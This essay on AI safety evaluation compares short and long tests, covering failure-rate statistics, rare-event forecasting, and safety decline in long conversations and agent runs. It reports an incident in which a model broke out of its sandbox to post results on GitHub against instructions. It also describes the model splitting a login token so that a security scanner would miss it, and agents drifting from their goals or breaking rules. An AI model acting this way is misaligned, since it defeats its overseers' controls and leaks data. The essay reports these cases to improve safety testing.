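Suppose a developer tests the shop owner's bookkeeping agent in 300 one-hour runs, and it never makes a payment it shouldn't. Its failure rate could still be as high as 1% an hour. If that rate stays constant, the agent's chance of failing at least once in a 100-hour run could be as high as 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

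Even that limit holds only if later hours are no riskier than the first, which one-hour runs can't test. If the failure rate is 1% an hour for the first ten hours and 2% an hour after that, the chance of at least one failure in 100 hours is 85%.

To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of 100-hour runs would contain a failure, the developer would need about 5,840 clean one-hour runs or 59 clean 100-hour runs, which total 5,900 hours. If the hazard rate is constant, short runs are as informative per hour as long ones, and the developer can do thousands of them at once. But only the long runs could reveal a hazard rate that rises after the first hour.

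The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 runs were ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, the results would still be consistent with the agent always failing on about 10% of similar tasks, because the developer has sampled only 30 tasks.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities face a version of this problem in which the agent's success is the bad outcome. To test whether an agent could set up its own infrastructure, for example, they may divide the task into milestones and run the agent a few times from just before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a record with no successes implies about an agent that later makes many attempts.

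In their example, the task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten tests at each. The evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The test results support this conclusion for up to 169 attempts at single milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

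The difference is so large because the test results are compatible with a success rate of nearly 9% at each milestone. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, while one that loses its progress needs four in a row. The chance of four in a row is about 0.006% from any given starting point, and 169 attempts contain 166 starting points.

Both figures assume that the agent never becomes more likely to pass a milestone than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. An agent that learns from its failed attempts would violate this assumption, and tests that start afresh each time can't check it.

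### Extrapolating from a small test to deployment

When a model never fails a test, a developer can learn more by measuring how close it came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce a harmful answer, including queries the model had refused. They found that the highest probabilities followed a regular pattern as the sample of queries grew.

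Researchers convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate the score of the riskiest query in a much larger sample.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a 0.034% chance (p) of producing a harmful answer, so −ln p is 8. The riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.25% chance, so −ln p is 6, which is 3/4 as large. If each further tenfold increase in queries also multiplies −ln p by 3/4, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a 1.1% chance and the riskiest of 100,000 a 3.4% chance.

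When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. A developer could use forecasts this accurate to judge whether to expect a problem, but not to set a precise limit. The method underestimated the risk of the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

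The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source. Real users may find new uses for a model, and attackers change their methods when the old ones fail, so the forecasts are likely to be less accurate in practice.

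A model's answers to the same query also vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
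| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe. With 10,000, Qwen is safer by ten percentage points.

Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues made a deliberately unsafe version of each model and corrected for how much more often it gives harmful answers. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers 20% of the time, 1,000 samples from it will contain about 200. If the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer. The estimated rate for the original model is then 0.01%, or one harmful answer in 10,000 samples.

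In their tests, this method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies the same idea by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model so that a small test better predicts its worst case in deployment. That would make clean tests more informative, but the model's worst failures could still be severe.

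These methods estimate how risk grows with the number of queries. Someone who uses an AI adviser for months also builds up a long history, which can change how the model behaves.

### Safety in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long interactions. For example, ChatGPT might point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later.

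Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured such a decline in three open-weight models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful request, and a classifier rated every reply. Across the two requests they tested, the share of safe replies was:

- **first reply:** 85–100%
- **sixth reply:** 38–61%
- **51st reply:** 15–44%

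Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the decline had occurred by the sixth reply, so a fairly short conversation would have revealed most of the decline, which a single prompt would have missed. The study had no comparison group of cooperative users and used only one automatic classifier, so it is better evidence about persistent attackers than about ordinary long conversations.

Length alone doesn't always make models worse. In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) asked three small models true-or-false questions at the end of conversations of up to 21 turns. Accuracy mostly held steady or improved as the conversations got longer. The exception was Qwen2.5, which after misleading messages became less accurate and less likely to say "I don't know".

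An experiment with agents separates length from other causes more clearly. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a safety rule, such as asking for approval before deleting any email. After unrelated conversation, the user asked the agent to resume the task. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule.

| | User repeats the rule | Rule appears only earlier in the conversation |
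|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long history | 1.0% | 12.4% |

Violations were about twelve times as common when the history was long and the rule was not repeated, but neither condition was a problem by itself. The long histories had only about 6,000 tokens, or roughly 4,500 words. No one in the conversations was trying to trick the agent, so this result is more relevant to ordinary users than the results from persistent attackers.

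Shen and colleagues also built a safeguard that finds the relevant rule, repeats it and checks each action before the agent carries it out. With this safeguard, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate of unsafe completions could still be as high as about 0.6%. But the runs were five repetitions of 103 scenarios, and counting each scenario only once raises that limit to about 3%.

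#### When more history makes a model safer

A long history can have opposite effects on different models. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same conversation, in which a fictional user came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. They tested each model with none of the conversation, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116.

GPT-4o's average risk score, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 0.77 to 1.50 and then 2.12 as the history grew. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly with longer histories, so a short test would have understated how safe they were. The study used one response to each of twelve prompts at each history length, which is enough to detect differences this large but not to estimate how often any one failure occurs.

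Results from real conversations are more mixed. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used chat histories from 18 people who had reported psychological harm. It gave models part of a conversation and scored the next reply. When 350 earlier messages were added, models failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of replies to suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%.

Moore and colleagues also estimated the effect of adding 100 earlier messages, after allowing for what the chatbot had already said. Romantic or similar relationship claims rose by about 6 percentage points and delusional content by about 4, while attempts to discourage harm fell by about 4. They found no clear effect on flattery or on helping people cause harm. Only long conversations had enough earlier messages to add, so some of the differences may reflect how those conversations differ from shorter ones.

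The length of a test can also determine whether evaluators see a model recognise a crisis. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a user's gradual descent into psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to describe the situation in clinical terms on day 3. Five models had done so by day 20, and eleven by day 30.

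Early recognition was not always good, since the researchers thought Claude Haiku 4.5 had treated the user as ill too soon. Recognition also didn't guarantee protection, since GPT-5.1 Instant described the problem clinically from day 7 but never advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. The test used only one conversation per model, so the exact days could change if someone repeated it.

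### Safety in long agent runs

Agents can also drift from their goals. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every agent it tested tended to drift in long, demanding runs with pressure to do something else. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most newer models resisted such pressure, but often drifted when their history contained the work of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Agents in use often take over from one another, and a test that starts every agent with a clean history would miss this inherited drift.

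OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-release evaluations had not revealed. They occurred during limited internal use of a model designed for very long runs. In one run, researchers told the model to post its results only to Slack. Where earlier models had given up, it spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to restrict its access, then posted the results publicly on GitHub.

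In another case, a security scanner blocked the model because it detected a login token. The model split the token in two and rejoined the parts later so that the scanner would not see it. Each step might have looked acceptable by itself. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews the whole run. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

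OpenAI doesn't say how many hours of use the model had before or after the changes, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. The episode is still strong evidence that short tests can miss serious failures, because the company had a strong incentive to catch them in its own tests.

### What evaluators do now

Many safety tests still use single prompts. Salmani and Lewis report that most multi-turn tests last three to ten turns, and Nicholls and colleagues report that earlier studies of mental health risks used 8 to 20. Neergaard and colleagues cite an average of 16 turns for real conversations. Tests of that length may be adequate for typical use, but reports of AI-associated delusions often involve hundreds or thousands of exchanges.

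Agent evaluations take longer, mostly for practical reasons. METR needs about 1,000 runs to test a model, which should take around a day, but technical failures, faulty tasks and checks for cheating usually extend this to at least one or two weeks. METR publishes results as it completes them and sometimes skips a model release because it lacks capacity, so its measurements don't follow a fixed schedule.

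Testing on a fixed schedule would help because a product can change between major releases. Nicholls and colleagues note that companies sometimes update models without announcing it. Evaluators could repeat the same small set of tests every month and run the full set after any large change to the model, its tools or the length of its runs.

Under the EU AI Act and the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers assess systemic risks partly through evaluations. According to Salmani and Lewis, neither document explicitly addresses the limits of single-turn testing. A regulator who receives a good safety score should therefore ask how long the tested conversations or runs were.

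Developers increasingly look for risk that builds up after release. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to detect warning signs that emerge over time. According to The Decoder, the company has also said an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

If a 5% failure rate is measured per conversation, one in twenty conversations contains an unsafe reply. If it is measured per reply and failures are independent, 64% of conversations with twenty replies will contain at least one unsafe reply.

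### The case for short evaluations

Developers can finish short evaluations before deciding whether to release a model, and they can repeat them after every change. If a developer will replace a model in six months, a one-year trial will end too late to affect the decision to release it.

But testing a model on a long history can be quick. Nicholls and colleagues collected all their responses to a 116-turn conversation in one day by giving the models a finished transcript. This method works for conversation length but not for outcome delay, because evaluators would still have to wait six months to see how a person's life changed over that time. It can also put a model in a situation it would not have reached by itself, since a safer model might have ended the delusional conversation at turn 20.

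Results from a retired model can still be useful. Its successor may have the same weakness, and people can remain dependent or in debt after a company withdraws the model that advised them. The results can also show whether an early measure predicted later harm.

Short tests also provide more cases for the same money. A thousand separate conversations are much better evidence about a failure rate than one conversation with a thousand replies, because an early mistake in a conversation can influence every later reply. The cause of a failure is also easier to find in a short test, because a long run may contain hundreds of actions, any of which could have caused it.

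Careful design can recover much of that clarity. Shen and colleagues varied the length of the history and whether the user repeated the rule, so they could identify the combination that caused the failures. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) kept simulated conversations at 16 user turns but varied how quickly the user's distress grew, which separates the effect of conversation length from the effect of how fast the crisis develops.

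### The case for long evaluations

One-hour tests cannot measure a harm that begins in the second month, no matter how many are run. A user may come to rely on an adviser over months, and a rule that a coding agent duplicated may cause no trouble until another developer changes one of the copies. Small risks also accumulate with use, and a response that is rated well immediately can still lead to a bad outcome.

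The main objection is that a long study may have too few participants to detect the harm. Suppose that, as in the AI Security Institute's trial, about 7% of people get noticeably worse within weeks whatever they discuss with the AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 9%, researchers would need about 2,900 people in each group. To detect a rise from 7% to 7.5%, they would need about 42,000 in each group. Even that smaller rise would mean 50,000 more people getting worse among ten million users.

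Long studies also lose participants, and other events in people's lives make the effect of the advice harder to isolate. Most short-term and long-term effects of online products have the same sign, so long follow-up will often just confirm the early result. Long studies are therefore best reserved for cases where a late reversal is plausible and would do serious damage. These include flattering advice and emotional dependence, where whatever earns a good early rating could also cause the later harm.

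### Four questions for choosing a horizon

To choose among short tests, long tests and monitoring, an evaluator can ask when someone must make the decision, when harm could appear, how long people could still undo it, and at what horizon a difference from the baseline would be detectable.

| Situation | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| Harm would appear before the decision | Test for at least that long before release |
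| Harm would appear later, and people could undo it for a while | Release to a limited group and check often enough to act in time |
| Harm would appear later, and nobody could undo it | Block the action, require approval or postpone the release |
| The harm would be too rare or small to detect | Publish how large it could be and keep measuring as use grows |

Checks need to be frequent enough to catch harm while it can still be undone. If an agent deletes a shop's files and the shop keeps backups for 30 days, the owner could check once a week and still have time to restore them. If the agent sends money to a fraudster who withdraws it within an hour, a weekly check would come too late to recover it, so the owner needs to approve large payments before the agent makes them.

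A limited release can also supply the exposure that pre-release tests lack. If a developer allows 1,000 runs a day for 30 days and detects no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. If use then grows to a million runs a day, there could still be up to 100 failures a day. That may be acceptable if each failure misplaces a receipt, but not if it empties a bank account. These figures also assume that the monitor detects every failure. If it misses half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 1 in 5,000.

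#### A health adviser

Some dangerous advice, such as telling someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine, could cause harm within days. Developers should therefore test for it before release, both in single replies and in conversations as long as those of the heaviest users. The tests should include users who are confused, persistent or mistaken, and conversations in which the AI has already said something wrong.

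Safety evaluations should also introduce possible answers one at a time, as a worried patient might. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of clinical questions. Spreading the possible answers over several turns made models worse at sticking to a correct answer or declining to choose a wrong one, with average losses of up to 30%. A model that had declined to answer was about as likely to accept a wrong suggestion as a correct one. An AI health adviser could therefore do well on a medical exam and still agree with a patient's wrong guess.

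After release, researchers could randomly assign users to different versions and measure symptoms after two or three weeks and dependence after six months. Each version should have enough users for researchers to detect the smallest harm that would justify changing it. Developers need to block advice that could kill someone, or involve a clinician, because waiting for a detectable difference in deaths would be indefensible.

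#### A coding agent

A coding agent's tests should last as long as the runs its users will give it, so one-hour tests are not enough for an agent that users leave working overnight. Some tests should begin with an important restriction that nobody repeats, and others should begin with another agent's unfinished, partly mistaken work. Evaluators should examine the whole sequence of actions, since harmless-looking steps can add up to something the user forbade.

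Developers can usually reverse a bad code change, so they can judge maintainability after release by having other people extend a sample of the agent's work over several months. But they can't take back a secret once it is published. OpenAI quickly closed its model's unauthorised GitHub post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it. That information was useful and fairly harmless, but the company could not have taken back a customer's password either. The agent should need approval to publish anything or delete live data, even if its test record is clean.

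#### A forecasting system

A forecasting system needs a score at each lead time people will use, such as three months for the shop owner's stock orders. Before release, the developer can check short forecasts against results and long forecasts for consistency with one another. The developer should label any longer lead times as untested rather than assume a skill curve will continue in the same direction.

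The developer should save each forecast and score it once the outcome is known, even if a newer model has replaced the one that made it. Until the system has beaten the base rate at a given lead time, users should rely on its forecasts at that lead time only for decisions they can still change. The owner might order half her stock now and decide on the rest a month before she needs it. She then loses less if the long-range forecast is wrong, and she can base the second order on a shorter-range forecast, which the developer can test sooner.

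### What a report by horizon should contain

A safety report should give results for each horizon separately, with the number of independent cases and the baseline. The table below does this for serious failures by a coding agent, using invented data. The upper limits are given at 95% confidence.

| Length of run | Independent runs | Failures | Upper limit on failure rate | Previous version's failures, same number of runs |
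|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 hours | 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 2 |
| 100 hours | 30 | 2 | 20% | 6 |
| Over 100 hours | 0 | – | Not tested | – |

A single average would give three failures in 3,330 runs, or 0.09%, and hide the possibility that 100-hour runs fail a fifth of the time. Readers can also use the table to avoid claiming too much. Each tested row covers 3,000 hours of use, and a rise from zero failures to two could easily be chance. If the two versions were equally safe, a gap as large as two failures against six would arise about a quarter of the time.

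The report should also specify:

- **the system:** the exact model version, its tools, its permissions and any safeguards
- **the horizon:** lead time, outcome delay, task length and exposure, wherever each applies, with the range expected in real use
- **the failure:** what counts as one, how serious it is, and how often the judge or monitor misses it
- **the starting conditions:** whether tests began with an empty history, a realistic one or one that already contained mistakes
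- **the next measurement:** its date, who will do it, and what result would make the developer restrict or withdraw the system

The last item is easiest to agree on before release. Once a product has millions of users, its developer has a strong incentive to explain away a bad six-month result, and a threshold written down in advance makes that harder.
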